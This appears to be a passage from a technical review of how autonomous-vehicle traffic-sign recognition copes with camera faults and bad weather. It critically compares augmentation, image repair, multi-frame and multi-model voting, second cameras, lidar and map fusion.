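The Florence software gives every configuration equal weight and applies one fault at a time, but on the road, faults depend on the weather, the light and each other. *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, by Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, describes augmentation software for the German dataset designed to reflect these dependencies. It can apply any combination of rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, steam on the lens, and dirt on the lens or the sign.

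Each effect has an opacity layer, which sets where and how strongly it changes the image, and a colour layer, which sets what it adds. The settings depend on the driving situation. For example, the amount of rain determines the number, length and thickness of the streaks, while the wind and the car's direction determine their slant. Effects also modify each other. Steam on the lens looks darker at night, and dirt on a sign weakens the reflective coating that makes the sign visible in the dark.

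The software generates new dirt and streaks for every image so that the network does not learn fixed patterns. This addresses the main weakness of the 36 reused dirt pictures. But the 2019 paper presents only the method and example images and reports no classifier's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the added realism helps.

A recent successor, *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), contains 105,500 images of fully artificial signs from 211 German classes. A neural network generated the dirt and wear, and the lighting is physically correct. Exact control of the lighting makes it possible to vary one condition at a time. The dataset simulates dirt on the signs but not on the camera.

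### Repairing the image before classification

Image repair leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a program that processes images before they reach it. Denoising smooths out random variation, deblurring is meant to undo the spreading of light, and inpainting fills in hidden parts.

Each can recover only so much. Blur weakens the fine detail in an image more than the coarse shapes. For a given fineness of detail, the camera records:

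recorded detail = K · true detail + noise

Dividing by K restores the detail but also divides the noise by K. If blur has reduced the finest strokes to a twentieth of their strength, K is 0.05 and the noise becomes 20 times as strong. To recover detail weaker than the noise, the program needs outside information about what such images normally look like. Modern repair networks learn this from pairs of damaged and clean images.

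*DFR-TSD* (2020) describes a complete system for traffic signs. One network identifies the problem in an image and sends the image to a matching repair network, and the system then finds and classifies the signs. Images without a problem skip the repair. The repair networks train mainly on the regions that contain signs, because an image can improve overall while its signs do not. A newer paper, *Traffic Sign Recognition Using Multi-Scale Enhanced Residual Network and Deformable YOLO*, describes a system that also enhances each image before searching it for signs. Its detector alone processes more than 40 frames a second, but the enhancement takes additional time.

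The usual way of scoring repairs does not test whether a classifier then reads the sign correctly. Parse and Pramod (2024), in *CDRSHNet*, repaired sign images with dirty lenses, rain, haze, shadows and codec errors, and measured how closely the results matched the clean originals. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

On real images they reached an average PSNR of 39.58 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of less than 3 on the scale of 0 to 255. The repaired images are therefore very close to the originals on average, but a sign's meaning can depend on a few pixels. For example, the numeral in a dark crop of 48 × 48 pixels might differ from its background by 40. If the repair closes the gaps in a 3 and turns it into an 8, it might change 15 pixels by 40 each. The mean squared error is then about 10 and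 the PSNR about 38 decibels, so a repair that shows the wrong speed limit can score almost as well as the average repair.

Repairing images has had mixed results in studies that measured recognition. *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution* (2024) sharpened small, blurred images of number plates, which raised the share of plates that software read entirely correctly from 9.9% to 39.5%. The share for good images of the same plates was 90.6%. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, found almost no benefit for faces filmed through turbulent air. Repairing every video lowered the average of three recognition measures by 0.07 points. Skipping the videos that were already clear produced a gain of 0.57 points instead, and training the repair and recognition networks together raised the gain to 1.0 points.

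The 2018 study of photographs compared repair with augmentation. Repair sometimes helped, but training the classifier on the degraded images gave the best accuracy. This is to be expected because repairing an image adds no information about the sign, so a classifier trained on degraded images can use all the available information without the extra step.

### Repairs that invent a sign

Any detail in a repaired image that was not in the faulty image comes from the repair network's training. Suppose a blurred number fits 30 and 80 equally well, and the training images contained three times as many 30s. The best guess is 30, which will be wrong for one such sign in four. A classifier trained on faulty images could output probabilities of 0.75 for 30 and 0.25 for 80. If a repair network instead produces a sharp 30, the image no longer shows the ambiguity, and the classifier that receives it may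 then label it 30 with high confidence.

Image-repair models can draw the wrong character. In the number-plate study, two older methods drew an "O" where the plate had a "U". *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this problem text-image hallucination. Diffusion models, which build up an image by removing noise in many steps, often produce text that is sharp and plausible but incorrect.

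Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, measured how often, using 847 real photographs that contain text. Their figures work out roughly as follows for every 100 words in the scene:

| Treatment of the image | Words read correctly | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain enlargement | 22 | 10 |
| Repair with a diffusion model designed for text | 42 | 37 |
| The same model, with unreliable text left unrepaired | 42 | 17 |

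Repairing the images nearly doubled the number of correct readings but almost quadrupled the number of wrong ones. If a car sets its speed by these readings, misreading a speed limit can be worse than not reading it at all.

The last row shows Hu and colleagues' remedy. A detector looks for text that the model is probably inventing and makes those regions more like a plain enlargement, so they stay blurred. This helped most with extremely small text, where the share of correct readings rose from 15.0% to 36.5%. Most readings of such text were still wrong, which is relevant to distant signs because they also appear small in images.

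More capable models do not remove the problem. *Reading the Unreadable* (2026) uses a language model to work out damaged text from its context and lists road signs among the possible uses, but it describes text restored this way as "a plausible inference rather than evidence". Context is also a weak guide to a speed limit, since many roads could plausibly have a limit of either 50 or 70.

The benefit of repair also depends on the kind of fault. *CLEAR* (2026), which combines repair and image understanding in one model, gained most from repair when the damage was uniform, as with blur, and least when foreign content such as graffiti covered part of the image. Ice, mud and cracks are more like graffiti than blur. Parse and Pramod note that older inpainting methods, which spread the surrounding colours into the gap, work for small damage but not for large missing areas.

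Video is a more trustworthy source for the hidden part of a sign, because another frame may show what the dirt covers. Parse and Pramod describe a 2021 method by Li, Zhang and colleagues that tracks the contamination from frame to frame and uses this motion to remove it. The filled-in pixels can then come from the actual sign, if each part of the sign is visible at some point on the approach.

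## Combining several frames and several classifiers

A vehicle usually photographs the same sign many times. At 90 km/h and 25 frames a second, the camera takes a frame every metre, so a sign that is readable from 40 m to 8 m appears in about 32 frames. One bad frame does little harm if the software also uses the others. The software can also run several different classifiers on each frame, since they may not all make the same mistake. Both methods work with the camera the vehicle already has.

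### From six lists to one answer

Stacking feeds the outputs of several classifiers, or of one classifier on several images, to a further classifier that makes the decision. A sliding window is a short run of consecutive images of the same sign. Atif and colleagues combined the two in their camera-failure study. With three frames and two classifiers, such as AlexNet and InceptionV3, the system works like this:

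1. The software takes the newest frame and the two before it.
2. Each classifier processes each frame separately and outputs its usual list of probabilities. Two classifiers and three frames give six lists.
3. The software joins the six lists end to end. With eight categories, this makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 numbers.
4. The further classifier receives the 48 numbers, but not the images, and outputs one final list of eight probabilities, which decides the answer.

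When a new frame arrives, the oldest one drops out of the window. The software keeps the earlier lists in memory, so it only has to classify the newest frame. The system of Atif and colleagues uses only the newest frame until the window is full.

The further classifier learns from training signs which combinations of lists go with which category. Atif and colleagues tried six simple types, of which k-nearest neighbours did best most often. It finds the training examples with the most similar numbers and chooses the most common label among them. This can correct regular mistakes. For example, if AlexNet tends to give diamond signs viewed from the side a probability of 0.6 for "stop" and 0.3 for "diamond", the nearest training examples will be diamond signs, and the final answer can be right even though AlexNet's was wrong.

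The method's weak point is that Atif and colleagues trained the further classifier on clean images, on which the networks below it are nearly always right. The training set therefore contained few of the errors that the further classifier is supposed to correct, and frosted or noisy signs can produce lists unlike any in that set.

One bad view can also outweigh two good ones. In an example from the sliding-window study by Atif and colleagues, AlexNet recognised a Belgian diamond sign with a probability of 0.999 in each of two views, but favoured "stop" in a third that was blurred and taken from another angle. The further classifier, a support vector machine, classified the three views together as "stop", whereas a simple majority vote would have identified the sign correctly.

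On clean images, sliding windows of two or three frames reached 100% accuracy on all three datasets. But the test sets contain only 419 separate German signs, 835 Belgian and 123 Italian, so zero errors on the Italian set is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%.

### What more classifiers and more frames gained

The next table gives the camera-failure study's accuracy losses, in percentage points, under the most harmful configuration of each fault. The first number in each cell is for two or three stacked classifiers on one frame, and the second is for one classifier on three frames.

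| Fault | Germany | Italy | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noise reduction | 52.30 → 37.71 | 67.64 → 60.00 | 75.45 → 77.25 |
| Wrong brightness | 35.69 → 6.93 | 63.33 → 51.00 | 66.67 → 62.04 |
| Broken lens | 46.17 → 11.22 | 28.04 → 21.96 | 51.34 → 46.95 |
| Ice | 22.43 → 2.39 | 59.88 → 40.66 | 44.55 → 37.49 |
| Failed colour filter | 7.34 → 0.72 | 11.13 → 3.00 | 38.76 → 35.33 |
| Blur | 5.92 → 0.00 | 28.47 → 21.00 | 14.57 → 12.10 |
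| Rain | 4.80 → 0.24 | 15.10 → 12.00 | 20.96 → 11.38 |
| Dirt | 0.73 → 0.00 | 9.75 → 5.00 | 2.43 → 0.96 |

Running more classifiers on the same frame helped only a little against the worst faults. The worst ice on the German images lowered the best single network's accuracy by 26.45 points, and stacking reduced this loss to 22.43 points. In some cases stacking lowered accuracy. Under the heaviest rain, the best single network classified about 86% of the Belgian images correctly, compared with about 79% for the best stack.

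Adding frames helped much more, at least on the German signs. There, a single classifier with three frames lost nothing to blur, dirt, dead pixels, condensation or missing demosaicing, and the worst loss from ice fell to 2.39 points. Noise still caused losses of up to 37.71 points on the German signs and 77.25 on the Belgian ones.

Using several classifiers and three frames together had mixed results. It reduced the worst German noise loss from 37.71 to 27.21 points, but raised the broken-lens loss from 11.22 to 14.32 points and the Belgian ice loss from 37.49 to 40.96. Atif and colleagues suggest that a second or third network may misclassify an image that one network classifies correctly, and that the extra lists then cause errors in the further classifier.

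The gains on the Belgian data are small, probably because the three images of each sign were taken at the same moment and have the same injected fault.

### Why the German gains are probably too large

As with the single networks, the study reports the best result for each fault, but this inflates the scores of combined methods more because they have more candidates. The best result is chosen from three candidates for one network on one frame, 18 for one network on three frames (each of the three networks can feed any of six further classifiers), and 24 for several networks. Even if all the candidates were equally good, the best of 24 would tend to score higher than the best of three.

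The team also seems to have scored one decision per sign in the three-frame tests, whereas the single-frame results cover all 12,570 images, including those of small and distant signs. The German three-frame losses correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of signs (2.39 points is 10 of 419). Most of the Italian losses are whole numbers of points, which suggests that the team scored about 100 signs, so a single sign changes the result by about one point.

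The German figures look even stranger when compared with simple voting. Under the worst ice, the best single network misread 27% of the images. If three frames failed independently at that rate, two or more would be wrong for 18% of signs, yet the three-frame system's reported error is 2.39%. With a broken lens, the single network misread 53% of the images and the three-frame system at most 11% of signs.

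Stacking can beat voting because it uses the full lists of probabilities, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since the same ice pattern covers all three frames. A more likely reason is that the scored windows contained easier images. If the windows came from the end of the approach, where the signs are largest, a single network might have done well on them too. The study does not give single-frame accuracy for the same images, so it is unclear how much combining frames helped.

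Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They added nine kinds of disturbance to image sequences of German traffic signs, including rain, darkness, motion blur, and a dirty or steamed-up lens. They used historical weather data and real street locations to determine which disturbances occurred together. Most disturbances stayed the same throughout a sequence, as they would when a car approaches a real sign.

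The classifier read up to ten frames of each sign, and after every frame the system took the most frequent answer so far. Ties went to the most recent of the tied answers, so the vote could only differ from the single-frame answer from the third frame on. Averaged over all ten positions, the error rate was 7.89% for single frames and 5.57% for the vote, a reduction of about 30%. At the tenth frame the vote was wrong 3.69% of the time, but part of that improvement comes from the sign appearing larger in the image, since single-frame errors also became rarer as the vehicle approached.

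This gain is much smaller than the German ones in Florence, but easier to trust because both figures cover the same images. The classifier had also trained on images with these disturbances, so combining frames improved results beyond what data augmentation had achieved.

### Voting among several models

An N-version system consists of several independently built models that do the same task and vote on the answer. The idea comes from conventional software, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. Unlike stacking, voting follows a fixed rule and needs no further classifier. Gao and colleagues compared four voting rules for traffic-sign recognition.

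Majority voting uses only each model's answer. Let hᵢₖ be 1 if model i answers "class k" and 0 otherwise. With T models, the result is:

the class k for which Σ hᵢₖ > T / 2, summed over the models

If no class passes this threshold, there is no result. With three models, two must agree.

Weighted voting gives each model a weight wᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the result is:

the class k with the largest Σ wᵢ · hᵢₖ

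Soft voting adds up the probabilities instead of the answers. If model i gives class k the probability gᵢₖ, the result is:

the class k with the largest Σ gᵢₖ

Weighted soft voting combines the last two rules:

the class k with the largest Σ wᵢ · gᵢₖ

Majority voting and soft voting can give different answers. Suppose two models favour "80" over "50", with probabilities of 0.55 to 0.45 and 0.52 to 0.48, while a third favours "50" by 0.98 to 0.02. The majority vote is "80", but soft voting chooses "50", with a total of 1.91 against 1.09. Soft voting is better here only if the third model's confidence is justified. On a bad image, one very confident wrong prediction can outweigh two correct predictions with probabilities only slightly above 0.5.

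### Scoring errors by severity

Gao and colleagues wanted the safest model to have the most influence, so they first had to define how dangerous each misreading is. They filled in a severity matrix, a table with a row for each true sign and a column for each sign the model might report. It covers all 43 German classes and has three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
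| 0 | No risk | Pedestrian crossing read as school crossing | 0 |
| 1 | Minor effect, accident unlikely | Speed limit of 60 read as a danger sign | 1 |
| 2 | Could cause a serious accident | Speed limit of 30 read as 80 | 10 |

The risk score multiplies the points for each kind of misreading, S, by the share of all test images on which it occurs, P:

risk score = Σ S · P

For example, EfficientNetB0 made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on 6,315 images. Its risk score is (17 × 10 + 27 × 1) / 6,315 = 0.031. AlexNet made 45 severe and 155 minor errors, so its score is 0.096, about three times as high. A model's weight in the vote is inversely proportional to its risk score.

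The team chose the levels and points by judgement, and some are debatable. Reading a limit of 120 as 60 counts as severe, just like reading 60 as 120, although it makes the car slow down rather than speed. Reading a stop sign as a general danger sign counts as harmless, although the car might then fail to stop.

To test the rules, the team trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the German signs. They used half of the test set to calculate the weights and the other half to compare the results:

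| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best single model, because two weaker models can outvote a better one. When all three disagreed, the system used the prediction from AlexNet, the least accurate of them, which can't have helped.

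Weighted soft voting made the fewest severe errors, 11 compared with 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone. This advantage is uncertain because errors tend to come in runs, so a single sign could account for the difference of six images. When the team repeated the test with a new random split, weighted soft voting made 14 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 16. Splitting the images at random also puts pictures of the same sign into both halves, so the team calculated the weights partly on the signs it then used for the comparison.

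Weighted voting without probabilities had no benefit here, because the result was always EfficientNetB0's prediction. Its weight was 0.573, more than the weights of VGG16 (0.301) and AlexNet (0.126) combined. In the second split, the weighted vote matched EfficientNetB0 in every figure. The study's accuracy of 97.13% for the weighted vote in the first split is therefore probably a misprint for 98.13%. In weighted soft voting, the two weaker models can still change the result when EfficientNetB0 gives two signs similar probabilities.

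The team also gave GPT-4o the severity matrix and each model's errors and had it choose the weights. Soft voting with these more even weights was slightly more accurate, at 98.50%, the highest of any system. But it made 13 severe and 42 minor errors, so it was not the safest by the team's measure.

None of these tests involved camera faults. Gao and colleagues measured robustness against attacks that make small, calculated changes to pixels. Under one strong attack, accuracy fell to 55.47% for EfficientNetB0 and 62.20% for weighted soft voting. Ice and dead pixels alter an image differently from these attacks, so the figures are a poor guide to how well voting would work with a damaged camera.

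### The arithmetic of shared faults

Voting helps most when the models fail on different images. Suppose three models each misread 5% of images, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. If p is the error rate of each model, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.05 this is 0.725%, about a seventh of a single model's error rate. The system will be wrong slightly less often than that, because two models can give different wrong answers, leaving no majority.

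Now suppose that half of each model's errors are shared, so that all three fail together on 2.5% of images. On the other 97.5%, each model errs independently about 2.56% of the time, and at least two are wrong on 0.19% of those images. The total is 2.5% + 0.975 × 0.19%, or about 2.7%. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of each model's errors common to all three | At least two models wrong |
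|---|---|
| None | 0.73% |
| A quarter | 1.67% |
| Half | 2.69% |
| Three quarters | 3.80% |
| All | 5.00% |

Adding more models does not solve this problem. If five models share half of their errors, the majority is wrong about 2.5% of the time, hardly less than with three models. If the errors were independent, the rate with five models would be 0.12%.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a study of voting among AI-written programs, defines redundancy effectiveness as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. In the example with half of the errors shared, voting lowers the error rate by 2.31 points instead of the expected 4.28, so the effectiveness is 54%.

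A camera fault can make models share nearly all their errors, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each of three models misreads 1% of clean images and 81% of images taken through ice, and ice affects 5% of all images. Each model then has an overall error rate of 5%, as before. On the icy images, at least two models are wrong 91% of the time, even if their errors on those images are independent. Overall, at least two are wrong on 4.6% of images, more than six times the 0.725% calculated with the simple formula. The ice is a common-cause failure, one fault that makes several supposedly redundant parts fail together. Someone who measured only each model's overall error rate would badly overestimate the benefit of the vote.

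The example also shows that voting can make things worse. When p is above 50%, 3p² − 2p³ is larger than p, so the majority is wrong more often than a single model, at least if the wrong models agree with each other. This may partly explain why extra frames made no difference under the heaviest noise on the Belgian signs, where a single network misread about 77% of images.

Differences between the models reduce the errors they share for other reasons. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured this for models that detect objects in images from the CARLA driving simulator. Their coverage measure is roughly the share of objects that at least one model in a group handles correctly. No voting rule can exceed this share, because a vote can't recover an answer that no model gave.

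YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of the same design, together had a coverage of 85.5%. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, together had 92.9%, although SSD was the weakest of the five programs in the team's main comparison. The results for three programs followed the same pattern.

High coverage only makes a gain possible, though. As Nagao and Machida added programs one at a time, coverage rose from 80.6% with one to 95.6% with five. The combined system's score, which also depends on the voting rule, reached 0.609 with four programs when at least half had to agree, compared with 0.588 for the best single program. Adding SSD as the fifth program lowered the combined score to 0.559.

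The networks in the sign studies could be more independent. All three networks in the Florence study learned from the same images, and Gao and colleagues also used one training set for all their models. The networks probably share gaps in their training, such as a lack of frosted signs. Training them on different data could help, but they would still receive the same image from the same lens.

### When the vehicle's motion helps

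Successive frames come through the same lens too, so their errors are not independent either. A vote over ten frames can fail only if at least five of them are wrong. With independent errors at the average rate of 7.89% reported by Groß and colleagues, this would happen for fewer than 0.06% of signs. The actual error rate they found at the tenth frame was 3.69%, more than 60 times as high. They explain that conditions such as rain or a steamed-up lens persist or change slowly, so the classifier repeats its mistakes. Multiplying the error probabilities of the frames, which would be correct for independent errors, made the system far too confident.

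Combining frames helps against a patch of dirt only if the frames are far enough apart. With a focal length of 1200 pixels, a sign 4 m to the side is 240 pixels from the centre of the image at a distance of 20 m. At 90 km/h and 25 frames a second, the next two frames show it at 19 m and 18 m, and it moves only 27 pixels in total. A patch of dirt larger than the sign can therefore cover it in all three frames. In frames taken at 30, 20 and 12 m, the sign is 160, 240 and 400 pixels from the centre, and the same patch is unlikely to hide it every time, so three well-spaced frames can be more useful than ten consecutive ones.

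The vehicle's motion does little to help with faults that cover the whole picture, such as thick ice, because every frame has the same defect. If the video stream freezes, the frames are identical, so a classifier gives the same result for each one and voting across them cannot correct an error.

If the noise pattern changes from frame to frame, three frames contain more information than one. Averaging the pixels of three perfectly aligned images would reduce the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Stacking and voting instead combine the answers after each network has processed a noisy image. If noise tends to push a network towards the same wrong category each time, the three answers agree on that category. This may be why noise was the hardest fault for the Florence system, although the study does not test this explanation.

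A longer window also has drawbacks. The software has to track each sign from frame to frame, or it may combine images of two different signs, and it has to start a new window for each sign. Processing also takes time. On the computer used for the sliding-window study, AlexNet needed 0.37 seconds per image, and the nearest-neighbour step added 0.19 seconds. A car at 90 km/h travels almost 5 m in those added 0.19 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten both times. Atif and colleagues consider them acceptable because they think vehicles rarely sample more than one image a second for sign recognition. But at that rate, a window of three frames would span 50 m of road at 90 km/h, and the car would pass many signs before the window was full.

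The best window length therefore depends on speed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, suggests shorter windows for fast driving and longer ones for slow city traffic. Slower driving also helps because it leaves more frames for each sign. The sign that appeared in 32 frames at 90 km/h would appear in about 58 at 50 km/h. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly attributes its system's results in towns, at night and in bad weather to these extra frames, which help the system recover signs that an obstruction or a change of light has briefly degraded.

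Combining frames cannot correct an error that recurs in every frame. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that if the detector repeatedly mistakes the same object for a sign, combining frames cannot remove the false detection, and the repeated answers take up space in the window.

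## Adding second cameras, maps and other sensors

Extra frames and classifiers help little when ice covers the windscreen in front of the camera. The vehicle then needs another source of information. For example, it can get the number on a speed-limit sign from a stored map, a radio message or a camera that does not look through the same piece of glass. Radar and lidar, the other main sensors on automated cars, are less useful for this because they mostly measure where things are.

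### What radar and lidar can detect

According to Possenti and colleagues, car radars typically use 77–79 GHz radio waves, which are about 4 mm long. They measure the distance, speed and angle of objects that reflect these waves, and they work well in darkness and bad weather. But the print on a sign is a thin layer of colour, so the plate reflects radar in much the same way whether it shows a speed limit of 30 or 80.

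Lidar is more useful because most signs have a retroreflective coating, which sends light back towards its source. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) explains that this makes a sign return a much stronger laser signal than its surroundings, so software can find it by signal strength. The review *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021) says that shadow, sunlight and darkness affect lidar less than they affect a camera, but the lidar signal also depends on the sign's angle.

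A lidar measures far fewer points than a camera has pixels. The Velodyne VLP-16, a common older model, has 16 beams spaced 2 degrees apart vertically. A sign 0.6 m across spans 1.7 degrees at 20 m, so at most one beam hits it. A lidar with points every 0.1 degrees in both directions would place about 17 × 17 points on the sign, about as coarse as the smallest images in the German dataset. This could reveal the sign's outline, which is enough to identify an octagonal stop sign but not to tell European speed limits apart, because those signs are all round.

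Lidar can also help a camera system identify which signs are relevant. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a camera-only system sometimes mistook the back of a sign for a readable front. Backs reflect laser light weakly, and adding lidar reflection data raised the precision for detecting them from 0.81 to 0.83. If the camera is blind, lidar can at least show that the car has passed an unread sign.

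### What a second camera protects against

A second camera can read the sign when the first has a scratched lens, a failed sensor or poor focus. It also helps against small patches of dirt, because a 10 mm bird dropping can block one camera's view without affecting another camera 30 cm away behind the same windscreen.

Fog, a fully iced windscreen and low sun affect both cameras. If the cameras are 30 cm apart and have a focal length of 1200 pixels, a sign 20 m ahead shifts by only 18 pixels relative to the sun between the two images. Glare that hides the sign from one camera will therefore almost certainly hide it from the other.

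The cameras may also share a processor that can crash, or a classifier that was never trained on frosted signs. Such common-cause failures limit the benefit of both a second camera and voting. Possenti and colleagues add that combining sensors can mask a fault without revealing which sensor is faulty, so a car could keep driving with a broken camera and no working spare.

The Florence experiments with the Belgian dataset applied the same fault to all three views of each sign, so they did not test the loss of one camera while the other two views stayed clean. The small gains on the Belgian signs are therefore no evidence against adding a second camera.

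### A study with a wide and a narrow view

*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) combines a camera with a 50-degree field of view and one with a 25-degree field of view. Both produce images 1920 pixels wide, so a sign 0.6 m across and 50 m away is about 25 pixels wide in the wide camera and 52 in the narrow one. A sign 4 m to the side leaves the narrow camera's view at about 18 m and the wide camera's at about 9 m. Each camera can therefore replace the other for only part of the approach.

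The system first reduces the number of colour levels, smooths the image and makes the detector's probabilities less extreme. It then calculates the entropy of each list of probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p · log p

The entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more classes. For each frame, the system uses the detections from the camera with the lower average entropy. It then takes a vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight to sharp, high-contrast ones.

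This selection step chooses one camera for the whole frame, so it can discard a sign that only the other camera saw. The published formula also divides by the number of detections, so it gives no value for a camera that detects nothing, such as a blinded one.

Joshi and colleagues used 500 one-second clips with American signs and traffic lights, 100 of them for testing. The table shows the results by driving condition for a standard detector, a version apparently trained on natural disturbances, and the full system. The scores are mean average precision, which measures both how well a system finds objects and how well it identifies them.

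| Condition | Standard detector | Trained on natural disturbances | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73.5% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| Town | 62.1% | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Night | 51.2% | 68.9% | 75.3% |
| Rain | 48.6% | 65.3% | 72.8% |

In rain, the full system scored 24.2 points higher than the standard detector, but changing the training alone gained 16.7 points. Gains for single disturbances included 7.3 points for dirt and 11.8 for sun glare on highways. These results are the most relevant to camera faults, although the software applied the disturbances to the area around each sign or light, not the whole lens.

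The study's best-known result is a fall from 37.4% to 18.2% in the "attack success rate", the share of signs and lights that the system misses or misreads. One table gives the same figures for a deliberate attack that makes calculated changes to pixels. Another lists bad weather, hidden signs and the delay from voting among the causes of most of the remaining 18.2%. The figures are therefore not a reliable error rate for dirty or damaged cameras.

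It is also unclear how much the second camera contributed. The paper gives two different figures for the drop in performance when one camera is lost, 14.7% and 18.3%. Either drop would bring the full system's overall score from 79.8% to below the standard detector's 70.2%, which is an average of the two cameras working separately. In 45 of the 500 clips, both views are crops from a single camera, so a scratched lens would affect both. Two other networks designed for several cameras scored 73.9% and 74.6%, compared with 70.2% to 72.1% for three single-camera detectors. This suggests a gain of a few points, though the networks also differ in design.

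The overall gain of 9.6 points is smaller than the gain in any of the four driving conditions (13.2 to 24.2 points), and the paper does not explain why. The preprint (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) gives the same overall scores but describes clips of at least 15 seconds and a different method for one processing step. These discrepancies make the exact numbers hard to trust.

A second camera also needs maintenance. Joshi and colleagues report that the overall score fell from 79.8% to 76.5% as the cameras' calibration drifted over 2,000 km, and recommend recalibrating every 500 km.

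### Combining a stored speed limit with a camera reading

A map can supply a speed limit even when the car has no working camera. Satellite positioning locates the car, and software matches the position to a road and looks up the limit stored for that road. The map also helps with limits that no numerical sign shows, such as the general limit that begins at a town's entrance.

In *A complete system to determine the speed limit*, Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai (2011) combined a map and a camera using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. For each source, the system divides a total belief of 1 between the possible speed limits and an undecided remainder. The belief it assigns to a limit from the camera grows with the number of successive frames in which the camera recognises the sign. The belief it assigns from the map depends on factors such as the quality of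 the positioning and the type of road.

To combine the sources, the software multiplies each belief from the camera by each belief from the map. It discards the products that contradict each other, such as "50" with "80", and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the camera reads 50 while the map has 80:

| Camera's belief in 50 | Map's belief in 80 | Combined belief in 50 | Combined belief in 80 | Undecided |
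|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 0 (no reading) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When the camera has a clear view of the sign, the system uses the camera's reading instead of the map's speed limit. If the camera sees the sign poorly or not at all, the system uses the map's limit. This works only if confidence in the camera's reading falls when the image is bad. A scratch that makes a 30 look like an 80 in frame after frame would increase confidence in the wrong limit.

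The preamble to the EU's rules for speed-limit assistants, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), says that a numerical sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. This is sensible when the map is out of date, but a system that applies it to every camera reading will also override a correct map with a misread sign.

Puthon and colleagues tested their system on French roads, driving one route in sunny and cloudy weather. The table shows the share of the distance over which each method had the correct speed limit.

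| Route | Map only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 km, mostly motorway | 81% | 48% | 86% |
| 20 km, mostly urban | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| 124 km, mostly motorway | 69% | 45% | 74% |
| 55 km, no motorway, sunny | 65% | 69% | 84% |
| The same 55 km, cloudy | 27% | 17% | 87% |

Excluding the cloudy drive, the map gave the correct speed limit for 73% of the distance driven, the camera for 54% and the two combined for 81%. The camera scored low both because it misread some signs and because many limits have no numerical sign.

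An earlier version of the system did worse than the map alone on all four routes. On the first, it was right for 67% of the route, compared with 81% for the map. The camera had been reading signs that applied only to motorway exits. The team fixed this by making the system also detect lane markings and the arrows below such signs, so it could determine whether a limit applied to the car's own lane.

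The cloudy result is puzzling. One or both sources were right for at most 44% of the distance, yet the combination was right for 87%. The combination can produce a limit that neither source ranked first, because the system remembers earlier limits and the map assigns some belief to several limits at once. But the paper does not explain why the gain was so large or why the map was so much worse under clouds. This drive is therefore weak evidence that a map can compensate for a camera with a poor view.

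The map and the camera can also agree on the wrong speed limit. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) gives the example of a car leaving a main road. Weighting the two sources differently cannot correct such an error. The paper suggests also considering the order of events, such as which signs the car has already passed.

### Outdated maps, roadworks and electronic signs

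A map does not depend on the car's camera lens, but it can be out of date. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* says that newly opened roads and errors in the navigation or positioning data can impair the system. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information* lists outdated, incorrect or missing map data as limitations, along with signs covered with frost, snow or dirt.

The camera matters most at roadworks, where temporary limits are often missing from the map. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of a system on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 fixed speed-limit signs in American work zones. The system read 21 signs correctly, missed 18 and made one false detection (95.45% precision and 53.85% recall). It had trouble mainly in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog.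 In such conditions, the camera can miss a temporary limit that is also missing from the map, although the two failures have unrelated causes.

Electronic signs can change their limit at any time, so a stored limit is unreliable. They are also hard to photograph because their lamps flicker too fast for people to notice and many cameras record an image row by row, so some rows capture the lamps when they are off. In the same study, four of seven electronic message boards appeared blurred or incomplete. The system read the speed limit correctly from the three clear ones.

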